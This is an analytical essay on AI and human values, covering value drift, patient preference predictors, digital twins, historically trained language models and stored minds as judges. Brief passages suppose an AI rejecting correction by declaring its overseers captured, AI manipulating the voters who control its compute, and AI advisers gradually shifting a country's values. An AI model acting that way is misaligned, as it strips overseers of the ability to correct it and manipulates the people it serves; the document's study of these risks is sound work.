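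Endorsement at the end is a weak safeguard by itself, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would gladly give it. Protection therefore depends mostly on the limit on how far preferences may move. Kanwal and Tran leave open how large that limit should be and what baseline to measure from, though they suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some systems and a human tutor for educational software. In the persuaded country, a limit on speed alone might never have stopped a change that took twenty years, and a rule against spreading factual error might not have caught the advisers, because they never lied.

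Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, ask what happens when everyone has an assistant that pulls them towards their own past values. In their model, the values best suited to social conditions drift at speed v. People learn from their surroundings at rate w, the assistant pulls them back with strength α, and it updates its picture of them at rate λ. For a single user and assistant, the user's values end up trailing the best-suited ones by a distance of

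(α + λ)v / λw

With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40v, twice what it would be without the assistant's pull. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24v. In the simulations, stronger anchoring also made populations slower to recover from sudden changes in conditions.

These results support frequent updating only if the drift is worth following. The model assumes it is, because it measures success as closeness to whatever values suit current conditions. If a company had created those conditions by rewarding people for giving up their privacy, the same lag would protect them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary, but their equations can't be used to determine when.

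### Protecting some values from a captured reviser

A designer can fix some of a person's values and leave others open to change. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes a layer of software that examines an AI's objectives before the AI pursues them. People could change the layer's rules by agreed procedures through its Value Revision Channel, because new technology and social conditions will expose mistakes in any fixed set. The channel would also use "value binding" to protect a few values from change by a future person or institution whose capture was foreseeable. Chang models this on Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

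The proposal resembles the unamendable clause in Germany's Basic Law. Chang adds the case of an employee who discovers that an institution is defrauding the public and that its rules forbid telling anyone. An AI that checked only for formal permission would help hide the fraud. Chang therefore tests whether an authority has followed the proper procedure, is accountable in substance, and shows no signs of capture. Any revision should also be reversible.

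Chang does not specify which values to protect or what would indicate capture, and leaves formulas and experiments to later work. Chang also admits that legitimate authority is hard to identify once an institution has been captured. Most importantly, the paper does not specify who makes the final decision on whether a reviser has been captured.

Each obvious candidate for deciding whether the overseers have been captured has a serious weakness. If the current overseers decide, captured ones will sincerely report that nothing is wrong. If the AI decides, it can reject any correction by declaring its overseers captured, and an AI with bad values would have the most corrections to reject. An outside body would be better, but there may not be one. *Resourced Authority* (2026) faces the same problem with a scheme that lets a broad electorate control how much computing power an AI agent receives.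 Its conclusion identifies the AI's manipulation of those voters as the central open question.

Chang's emphasis on foreseeable capture suggests a partial remedy. People could agree in advance on signs of capture that others can check, as Odysseus did with his crew. Before the advisers arrived, the persuaded country might have barred the repeal of a privacy law while the company that advised the voters stood to profit from the repeal. A later commission could check the company's accounts more reliably than it could judge its own sincerity. How much evidence of capture to demand would still depend on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, as it did for the Russian nobleman's wife. The rule would also miss any form of capture its writers had not imagined, such as advisers who changed people's values without profiting.

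## AI models of individual people as interpreters of their past wishes

An assistant that serves Alice's original preferences still has to work out what they imply for situations she never mentioned. Families of unconscious patients face the same task with far more at stake. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. S, a married woman of 26, suffers severe brain damage from lack of oxygen after her heart stops at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She never signed an advance directive, and her parents and husband are deeply divided over what she would choose.

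In many countries, the people deciding for S are supposed to use *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the patient would have. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) point out in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* that this combines a factual question with a moral claim. The question is what S would choose in her present circumstances if she had the capacity, and the claim is that others should do what she would have chosen. The main alternative is the *best-interests standard*, under which others do whatever would be best for her overall.

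Relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would choose. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices in hypothetical scenarios. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had picked them or when the two had discussed treatment beforehand. Surrogates are "barely better than chance" only in cases where no treatment is clearly better on medical grounds, though Earp and colleagues use that phrase for surrogates in general.

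In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed using statistics to help relatives, an idea that *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces back to 2007. Researchers would ask thousands of people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record their age, religion, education and so on. A computer could then estimate what most young women with S's background would choose. Critics objected that S might not be like most young women, and that the estimate would ignore her own reasons.

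### The personalised predictor, step by step

To build the personalised version that Earp and colleagues propose, developers would *fine-tune* an ordinary language model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text, here text that S wrote or that describes her. They might use her emails, blog posts, medical records and transcribed conversations with her doctor. While she was well, she could have added answers to a questionnaire about treatments, or played a game that made her weigh a longer life against pain or cost. After her collapse, her husband and parents could add what they knew. Developers can give some texts more weight by repeating them more often during training, so that her medical records count for more than her shopping history.

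Her doctors would then describe her condition to the model and ask whether she would want tube feeding. They would also ask how she would want others to decide, for example how much say her parents should have. For each answer, they would ask how strongly she would feel about it. The model would return a prediction, ideally with an estimate of its reliability.

Such a model might also give reasons for its predictions. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues imagine an example in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). Their model cites a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. John's family could look up the email and decide how seriously he meant it.

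Whoever has legal authority, usually the family, would make the decision. They would read the model's prediction and choose how much weight to give it, unless the patient had left instructions about that too. S's writings would be the archive, her loss of capacity the trigger, and the model an interpreter that her relatives could overrule.

### What the tests measured

Nobody yet knows how well this would work in a hospital. According to Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate by October 2025. Muhammad Ahmad, a fellow at the University of Washington, planned to test models on patient data from Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. Earp and colleagues were still working on their own prototype in April 2026.

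*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the closest thing to a working predictor, which was developed using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The developers included Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had earlier criticised the personalised predictor. Earp and colleagues count it as an early relative of their proposal, but its developers present it as a version of Rid and Wendler's statistical tool.

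Other researchers have tested general-purpose language models. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed 28 choices by each of 50 synthetic cancer patients to GPT-4 and had it predict 20 more. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), they gave the model up to five choices that each of 605 synthetic patients had made between donor kidneys and had it predict another. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues had 15 real people aged 41 to 68 describe their values to a system built on GPT-4o, then decide whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios.

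| Who or what made the predictions | Whose choices | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and other surrogates | 2,595 patients | 68% |
| Machine-learning model | Swiss survey participants | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, cancer treatments | 50 synthetic patients | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, donor kidneys | 605 synthetic patients | 80.0% with five earlier choices |
| GPT-4o, resuscitation | 15 people, 75 decisions | 74.7% |

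The predictors answered different questions, so the table can't show which is best. The kidney result looks strongest, but the researchers generated those patients from a statistical model fitted to real people's choices. Each synthetic patient's choices come from a formula that weighs waiting time against how long the kidney will last, with some random variation. The formula leaves out concerns such as losing one's faith or worrying about a sister. GPT-4 can evidently pick up the formula's weights from a few examples, but this is much easier than working out from S's emails what she wanted.

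Sim and colleagues report a higher figure than the one in the table. Their participants agreed with the system in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but they judged it after reading its reasoning. The choices they had made beforehand matched its recommendations in only 56 cases. In the other nine cases of agreement, they had first chosen the opposite and then changed their minds.

On the published choices, a crude predictor that gave everyone the group's most common answer to each scenario would have been right 53 times. The system was right three more times, but with so few people, that is weak evidence that it had learned anything about them as individuals.

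The nine reversals may matter more than the accuracy. The system may have reminded people of something they cared about, as a good doctor might, or it may just have persuaded them. Sim and colleagues conclude that influence ran in both directions. Someone who builds an archive by talking to an AI could therefore record values that the AI suggested, much as a patient drafting a directive under pressure could record her psychiatrist's values.

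### Why 85% can mean so little

The best-known evidence on simulating individuals comes from outside medicine. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered surveys as that person. The agents scored 85% on a measure called *normalised accuracy*:

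normalised accuracy = share of a person's answers the agent gets right ÷ share the person repeats two weeks later

The division is reasonable, because people don't answer consistently, and an agent shouldn't have to match a person's answers better than that person does. But it makes the score higher than the share of answers the agent got right. If people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that gets 68% right scores 85%. Writers on both sides of the medical debate have obscured this difference. Earp and colleagues cite the result as an accuracy of about 85%, and Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, as correct inferences 84% of the time.

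Accuracy and normalised accuracy can both be high even when a model uses no information about the individual. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would refuse resuscitation in a certain condition, and patients repeat their own answers 90% of the time. A model that predicts refusal for everyone has an accuracy of 80% and a normalised accuracy of 89%, but it is wrong about all 20 patients who would want resuscitation.

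A correlation across people reveals this failure because it measures whether people with higher predicted scores actually give higher scores, and a model that gives everyone the same answer cannot do well. But a model that placed every patient two points too low on a ten-point scale would still correlate perfectly. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore uses accuracy together with two correlations, one across people and one across a single person's answers. The second correlation can also overstate how well a model predicts an individual's views. Almost everyone would rather have pain relief than a ventilator, so a model based only on this shared preference will reproduce part of almost any patient's ranking.

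A *digital twin* is a model built from one person's real responses to answer new questions as that person would (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). Much recent work uses Twin-2K-500, a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 Americans. It provides 500 answers from each person for building the twin and 88 for testing it (*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, 2026).

Even detailed records like these predict only moderately well how individuals differ. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' answers to one questionnaire about the respondents themselves had an overall correlation of 0.46 with the real answers, so they accounted for about a fifth of the variation (0.46 squared). The twins' answers correlated reliably with the real ones on 35 of 38 questions about the respondents, but on only 11 of 16 about the organisations where the respondents worked, a topic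 the original survey had not concentrated on. An archive is most useful for questions its author did not cover, and the twins were less dependable on those.

Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, ran a test that comes closer to consulting an archive. They built personas from the answers members of a Dutch survey panel gave before 2023, then compared the personas' responses with the same people's later answers. The personas helped reproduce the spread of opinion in the group, especially on matters tied to stable values, but were of limited use for predicting individuals. They did worst on subjective questions and rare answers. Newer language models may not solve this, because performance depended more on the pattern of human answers than on the choice of model.

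*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models estimate personality from people's writing. Many models had a low average error because their estimates stayed close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. A family with an ordinary relative could do nearly as well by asking what most people want. The twins are least reliable for unusual people, whose families most need a model of them.

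### What fills the gaps

Marchegiani argues that a personalised predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If a woman wrote to a friend last month that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and "hooked to a machine", her family should read the message. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, drawing on opinions common in the original language model's training text. Her family would then have a guess based on other people's opinions that looks like evidence of her own wishes, perhaps even written in her style.

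Marchegiani's hardest example involves conflicting evidence. For most of her life, a woman belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often repeated this in messages and posts. Recently, she wrote to a close friend that she was losing her faith and rethinking the matter, but she hid this from her family because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the older view because it appears more often, but the values people record most often may be the ones they find easiest to say aloud. Developers could give recent texts more weight, but she was still expressing the old view to her family when she wrote to her friend.

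Marchegiani would instead have software search the patient's messages and show the family relevant passages word for word, with the date, the recipient and a link to the original. This is clearly more honest, although it exposes more of the patient's private life and that of her friends. But it still requires interpretation. In Marchegiani's sample output, the software lists "My faith is a big part of who I am" as a reason to think the patient might want treatment, and her registration as an organ donor as a reason to think she might not. Both classifications rely on assumptions about what believers and donors typically want, which is the kind of assumption Marchegiani objects to in the predictor.

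The claim that a predictor is unnecessary is also strongest when one message settles the question. But S may have left two hundred small clues and no clear statement. She might have given up a job to nurse her father, hated asking for help, and cried at news stories about people waking from comas. An old friend could weigh these clues and reach a view that no single quotation would support. A model might be able to do the same, but no test so far compares a model's conclusion with the one relatives would draw from the same passages.

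The answer also depends on which texts developers include, how often they repeat them in training and how they word the question. Earp and colleagues accept a critic's point that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as politeness, can change what a model returns. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on medical records could therefore present a community's distrust of hospitals as one patient's wish for treatment.

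Suppose a citizen of the persuaded country builds a model of her grandmother from letters written before the AI advisers arrived, and asks the model whether an adviser should pass on what a child tells it in confidence. The letters don't mention advisers. If the language model learned from present-day text, it may fill the gap with the present-day opinion that secrecy is selfish, and express it in the grandmother's style. The citizen would take this as independent support for the change in values she was trying to examine.

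### When nobody can check the answer

Doctors would use a predictor on patients who can't correct it, unlike the people researchers can test it on. Ahmad told Ars Technica that he can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. Earp and colleagues add that even a recovered patient may not be a reliable check, since the illness may have changed what the patient wants. They point out that relatives' guesses have the same problem, so nobody knows how much of the measured accuracy of either relatives or predictors carries over to real emergencies.

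Wishes also change while people still have capacity. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, who at 12 refused a heart transplant and insisted that she would not change her mind. A model trained on her words that week would surely have predicted refusal, and it would have been right about her wishes at the time. The real girl on whom the case is based later accepted the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad. If she had lost consciousness before reconsidering, the model's accurate prediction would have counted against treatment, and nobody would have learned what she would later have thought.

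Some of the same researchers therefore propose a *digital life model*, which would simulate how a person's outlook might develop, using evidence of how similar people changed in similar situations. Such a model would predict what a person will come to value, whereas most archives are meant to preserve what the person valued earlier. A digital life model of Parfit's young Russian would probably have predicted that he would become a contented landlord. His wife could not have learned from it whether he had gained insight or been spoiled. If she had deferred to the prediction, she would have put his later wishes for the estates ahead of his current ones before he had even changed.

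Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, raises a different problem for models trained only on the past. Carter argues that substituted judgment should consider both a patient's earlier decisions and her present settled dispositions, such as the pleasure Margo took in her days. A model trained only on Margo's earlier writing would lack evidence of those dispositions, though a carer who saw her every morning would have it.

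### Prediction and authorisation

Even if a model could predict your vote without ever being wrong, election officials shouldn't count its prediction as your ballot if you stay at home. The philosopher Marco Annoni makes a similar objection to preference predictors. As Marchegiani summarises the exchange, Annoni holds that respecting someone's autonomy takes more than finding out what she would prefer. She must have expressed the preference through a "specific act of self-determination", such as signing a directive. Earp and colleagues reply that a personalised predictor draws on the patient's own recorded words and behaviour, and so keeps a connection to her authentic values.

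Annoni seems right that a prediction is not a decision. John's email about a friend's father is some evidence of his attitude, but he wasn't giving his doctors instructions when he wrote it. A husband's guess about S is also only a prediction, yet someone has to decide whether to go on feeding her. It is reasonable to treat a model's output as evidence of what the patient would have decided, to be weighed with other evidence, with no authority of its own. A model trained on Mrs Cornel's letters might have shown which reading of her 2015 clause was likelier, but its output would not have had the authority of a clearer clause signed by her.

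The distinction will matter in practice if predictors get better. The Bioethics Today editorial *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that relatives and doctors might then be morally or even legally obliged to follow the prediction rather than do what they think best for the patient. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes also using predictors to improve best-interests decisions. In those decisions, what the patient would probably have wanted is one consideration among several, so a mistaken prediction does less damage.

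People can also give a model's output authority it would otherwise lack. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that a model draft a patient's advance directive while she is well. She would correct the draft and sign it, and her signature would make the prediction her own decision. This would catch many errors if she challenges the draft and doesn't just let it persuade her, as some of Sim and colleagues' participants may have done. It would not help with a situation neither she nor the model had thought of.

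Alternatively, she could appoint the model as her representative, as she might appoint her sister. Its answers would then have some authority even when they were wrong, because she chose who should answer. But her sister can visit the ward, notice that she smiles at the nurse, and refuse to go through with something that feels like a mistake. Doctors can also ask the sister to explain her decision and hold her responsible for it. Some participants in the resuscitation study imagined a compromise in which the AI would speak for them but a human would have to approve the decision.

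S left no signed instructions and appointed nobody to decide for her. If a model estimated a 70% chance that she would want tube feeding to continue, her parents and husband would still have to decide what to do about the 30% chance that she would not. If they continued it now, they could still stop later, whereas her death would be final. But each further month might be one she would have dreaded. The estimate would not end their disagreement, but if the model also showed the emails it was based on, they could at least argue about something S had written.

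## Language models trained only on texts from the past

Developers have to train a model of one person, such as S, partly on other people's text, most of it recent. A whole period leaves far more writing than one person does, so they can train a historical language model on that writing alone. The commissioners in the persuaded country could consult such a model.

### How developers build one

Economic historians in Zurich lead one of the best-known projects, Ranke-4B. Its models have four billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to iamwil's *History-LLMs Project*, the team trains them on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a dated collection of 600 billion. The five versions have cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, so a historian can ask them all the same question and see where the answer changes. A forum discussion, *On what data is it trained?*,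 quotes an example from the project's description, in which asking the 1913 model about the gravest dangers to peace produces an answer about tensions in the Balkans or the ambitions of Germany and Austria.

The Zurich team trains its models from scratch. Telling an ordinary chatbot to answer as if it were 1913 would be cheaper, but no instruction can fully remove what a model learned in training, as Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs*. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war and the Holocaust that followed.

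Developers choose cutoff dates for different reasons. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, whose training text ends with 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ended the training text for TypewriterLM just before the First World War. Someone building an archive of values would need a cutoff before the influence they distrust, and they may only be able to identify that influence afterwards.

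Keeping later text out of the training data is hard. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date, and a book from 1925 may have a new preface in its 1960 edition, as The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* points out. Levine and colleagues used software to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but talkie-1930 still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the library's records, which can date every volume of a journal by the year the series began.

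Transcription can also introduce later knowledge into the training texts. Software has to turn scanned pages into text, and older programs make so many mistakes that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from their output as from human transcriptions. Newer AI systems are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into old documents.

A newly trained model only continues whatever text it receives, so developers must also teach it to hold a conversation. Examples written by people today would also teach it modern manners and opinions, so Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter-writing. They then used a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rate talkie's replies and trained talkie towards the better ones. This process led an earlier version to answer in bulleted lists, and Levine and colleagues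 accept that some modern influence remains.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing each training answer to contain only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But modern models still wrote many of the questions and helped select the examples, and a vocabulary check can't stop them from favoring passages that agree with modern views. The trained model could then use period words but disagree with us less than people of the period did. The Zurich team aims to interfere as little as possible with the value judgments its models acquire from old text, according to SourcePulse's *history-llms*.

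Several more models came out in 2026. Luo and colleagues tested whether four of them could explain events from before their cutoffs and give the right year:

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Earlier events explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | British, 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 0.2% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% |
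| talkie-1930 | English, up to 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% |

By the same standard, none of the four models could explain more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. This suggests that few facts had leaked, but the test detects leaks poorly because the models could explain so little even about their own periods. Luo and colleagues add that later social values may have leaked too. These are harder to find because attitudes can't be dated the way elections and treaties can.

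Developers have also begun to train models in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of classical Chinese. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle for small models. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, describes building one with a 1900 cutoff for about $80.

### ProgressGym and the prediction of moral change

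These projects try to capture a single moment. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to capture how values change over time. They worried that AI systems trained on today's opinions would reinforce those opinions and stop the kind of moral progress that ended slavery. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first and made two models for each of the nine centuries.

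Each century's models are two versions of Llama 3, a modern model, trained further on text from that century. The thirteenth-century models therefore started with everything Llama had learned from the modern internet, which makes them weak evidence of what medieval people valued.

To compare the models' values, Qiu and colleagues put 5,104 questions to each, covering moral dilemmas, values and views of the world. They condensed the answers into a list of 19 numbers, written φ. An algorithm then has to align an AI system with a simulated human population, played by the historical models, as one century gives way to the next. In the simplest task, called Follow, the algorithm's score is

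U = Σₙ ⟨φ(ŝₙ), φ(θₙ)⟩

where ŝₙ is the model of century n, θₙ is the AI system at that point, and the brackets measure how similar their two lists are. An AI system scores well if it keeps up with each century's values. In the second task, Predict, it earns more for resembling centuries that haven't arrived yet. The third, Coevolve, lets influence run both ways, because the simulated population also learns from the AI's output. The score there depends on whether the population ends up closer to the values of later centuries.

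Qiu and colleagues tested two simple kinds of algorithm on these tasks. One keeps relearning people's preferences as they change, and the other projects the trend forward. Both are useful if later values are better, which the scoring assumes. An algorithm in the persuaded country that foresaw the contempt for privacy and adopted it early would do very well on Predict. ProgressGym can therefore measure whether an AI system keeps up with moral change, but not whether the change was progress, which someone has to judge separately.

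Qiu returned to the problem behind Coevolve in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), written with other colleagues. They found that the diversity of real conversations with ChatGPT dropped suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. This fits the idea that people and models narrow each other's views, although a change in who was using ChatGPT could have a similar effect.

### Whose values the model learns

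The Ranke-4B description invites readers to imagine interviewing "thousands of educated individuals from 1913", a group that excludes most people alive then. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes an opinion piece by the psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues, who hope to use historical models to study the minds of past societies. They concede that surviving texts tend to come from elites and may be hard to generalise from.

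Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text. Records of the Old Bailey, the London court where many poor people spoke as witnesses and defendants, make up 0.07%, and even there a clerk chose what to write down. The corpus contains far more about servants, women and colonised peoples than by them. A model trained on it can reproduce what a colonial official believed Indians wanted, but has much less evidence of what Indians wanted. Göttlich and colleagues report a warning from a researcher named Ahmad that such models may reproduce colonial hierarchies, because those hierarchies shaped which documents survived and which ones libraries digitised.

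Even the people who did publish disagreed. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, point out that people in 1876 disagreed as much as people do in 2026. Their test has 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was in bringing Western education to India. The nationalist historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced it themselves, before Macaulay wrote his famous minute. A British government report of 1882 gave Macaulay the credit. A model that gave a single answer for the period would misrepresent at least one of these two sources.

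It may also misrepresent the date. The historian Benjamin Breen, in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, calls talkie-1930 a free-floating index of ideas from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. When asked who was president, it sometimes named Herbert Hoover, who held the office in 1930, but it also answered "Mr. Buchanan", who left office in 1861. A cutoff sets only the latest date a view could come from. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from between 1800 and 1900, so its answer to a question might reflect the views of people who had died long before 1913.

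One remedy is to ask the model to answer as several different people, such as a mill worker, a bishop and an Indian journalist. Underwood and colleagues tested this ability by having models write passages suited to a particular author or publication. They scaled the scores so that genuine passages would average 90. The version of talkie-1930 trained for conversation scored 32.9, and the best modern model, GPT-5.6, scored 71.7. Modern models still tend to exaggerate how the past differed from the present, by making women too pious or scattering "thee" and "thou" through dialogue.

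Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may be modern models that have learned to detect such mistakes, rather than models with no knowledge of later events. That may be right for a classroom, but in the persuaded country a modern model would have the same fault as the citizen's model of her grandmother, and might present today's opinions as those of an earlier time.

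### Votes for women and the errors of an archive

In March 1913, suffragists marched through Washington the day before Woodrow Wilson became president, as Richardson recounts in *August 18, 2026*. Women could vote in some western states, but most American women could not. Suppose Congress had trained a model on everything in print that year and given it a veto over who could vote.

Nobody can be sure how a language model trained only on older texts would have answered if asked whether women should vote, because those texts would have included both suffrage pamphlets and sermons against suffrage. They would also have included a century of books whose authors mostly assumed that men would govern. If the model's answer had been no, it would still be no today, because its training text would never change. The experience of women who could vote in Wyoming, and whatever their neighbours learned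 from watching them, would have had very little influence on the answer compared with the older books.

This is the most serious objection to giving such an archive authority. People came to support votes for women after hearing arguments and seeing the results, not under the influence of a company or a drug. Yet the model would have treated their change of mind the same way as the repeal of the privacy laws in the persuaded country, since both depart from what earlier people wrote. An archive preserves the mistakes of its time along with what it got right, and nothing in the text marks which parts are mistakes.

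A defender might point out that the 1913 record also contains the principle that governments need the consent of the governed, which implies votes for women, but most of the people who wrote those books did not draw that conclusion. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had people talk to talkie-1930, and some of them noticed the same conflict. The model endorsed equality in general but made judgments about particular groups that contradicted it. Somebody has to choose between the principle and the judgments, as judges do when they interpret old constitutions, and a person today who chooses the principle is using present values to correct the archive.

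### Raising an alarm without deciding

A more limited use of an archived model would be to identify questions for review. The commissioners could put the same few thousand questions to the old model and to people today, and list those on which the answers differ most. A large difference would trigger an inquiry, but the model's answers would not count as a vote in it. In 1913, this procedure might have led to hearings on votes for women, where suffragists could have explained why the older view was wrong. The inquiry would need a deadline, after which the present decision would stand. Otherwise, opponents could keep women from voting by prolonging the hearings.

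Most such alarms would probably be false. Suppose opinion has moved sharply on forty questions in twenty years, and manipulation explains four of the changes. A model that flags every sharp change will flag all forty, so 36 of its alarms will be false. The commissioners would still need other evidence, such as how the advisers' owner made its money. But the list would be useful, because people who grew up with a change may not know it happened.

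It is less certain that people would notice the alarm. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to talk to either talkie-1930 or a modern model, GPT-5.5. Participants also tried to predict how their model would judge moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support her. Before and after these tasks, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good.

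At the start, most participants thought that values had declined. Those who talked to talkie-1930 lowered their rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66, while their rating of people today hardly changed, so the decline they perceived disappeared. The perceived decline barely changed in the group that talked to the modern model. Participants who talked to talkie-1930 were also more likely to agree that they now saw the past and present differently, but not significantly more likely to say that they had reconsidered their own values.

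One participant did wonder which of our beliefs future generations will find shocking. But people mostly questioned the model about women, race and homosexuality, where they expected the past to look bad. Citizens of the persuaded country might likewise ask their grandparents' model about closed doors and private letters, find the answers cold and suspicious, and become more confident that the country had improved.

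The experiment can't show that this would happen, because Yakura and colleagues measured opinions only minutes after a single session and the models differed in much more than their dates. Still, it is a reason not to let people choose all the questions. An inquiry would do better to start from the arguments earlier people gave for privacy and require the commissioners to answer them.

### Today's text as a future archive

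Someone in 2050 who suspects that AI has changed people's values will want a record from before it did. Text from 2026 may already be too late. In 2025, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that words language models favour, such as "delves", had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts. From this they estimated that people had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

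A text written with AI help can still be evidence of its author's values. A woman who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter to her council may mean every word. But a future reader can't tell her letter from one in which the chatbot suggested the complaint, and a model trained on millions of such letters would learn the chatbot's preferences along with the writers'.

The simplest precaution is to keep a separate copy of text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This archive would have a large advantage over the 1913 record because it would include many people who published on the web but would never have got a book into Harvard's library. By then, however, recommender systems had influenced what people posted for years by rewarding some kinds of post over others. Anyone worried about this would need an earlier cutoff, when fewer people were online. Later text would still be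 useful if publishers recorded which passages a person wrote, but they would have to start before anyone needed the information.

Older archives need protection too. Libraries may want to replace their error-filled transcriptions with cleaner ones made by AI, but Levine and colleagues have seen such systems add modern facts. These systems might also soften opinions, which would be much harder to notice. If the company behind the advisers had retranscribed the old parliamentary debates, the commissioners would need the scanned pages or the paper originals to find out what members had said about private letters.

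## Emulated founders and reset AI systems as the final judges

The commissioners could learn from the paper originals what members of parliament had said about private letters, but not what those members would have said about AI advisers. If one member had left behind an emulation, the commissioners could explain to it what an AI adviser is and ask for its view. Nobody can build an emulation yet. Saad (2025) calls progress towards detailed copies of human brains modest and thinks they may be decades away. Developers might sooner build a new AI system that holds a founder's values, although today's models of individuals predict people's answers only moderately well. Either would be a *stored mind*, and several writers have asked what would happen if a society made one its final judge.

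### How a stored mind could keep judging

The most detailed account is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for the research group Forethought. They assume that developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They then ask whether an institution could follow its founders' values for millions of years. Writing alone would not be enough. The Bible, for example, doesn't record enough of its writers' views for anyone to learn what they would think about a dilemma created by new technology. A stored mind would contain far more detail and could answer questions.

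Keeping the file intact is the easy part. Suppose that a stored mind takes up a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) and that each bit of computer memory has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any day. The institution keeps five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value once a day. An error survives only if at least three of the five flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

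10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³²

The chance that even one bit of the mind is corrupted over a billion years is then about 1 in 10,000, assuming that errors are independent and that somebody keeps replacing worn-out hardware. An earthquake would damage all five copies at once, so the institution would also keep complete sets of copies in distant places.

Error correction protects a file, but it doesn't stop a running mind from changing. A judge who works for decades keeps learning, and at the end may value different things. Finnveden and colleagues therefore describe a procedure that relies on fresh copies:

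1. Ordinary AI systems handle routine cases and try to do whatever the stored judge would recommend.
2. When a case is new or the stakes are high, the institution starts a copy of the judge from the original file. This copy has had no chance to drift.
3. The institution starts several such copies and briefs each one differently, for example by presenting the arguments in another order. Some copies can advise on how to brief the others.
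4. The copies compare their conclusions and debate them.
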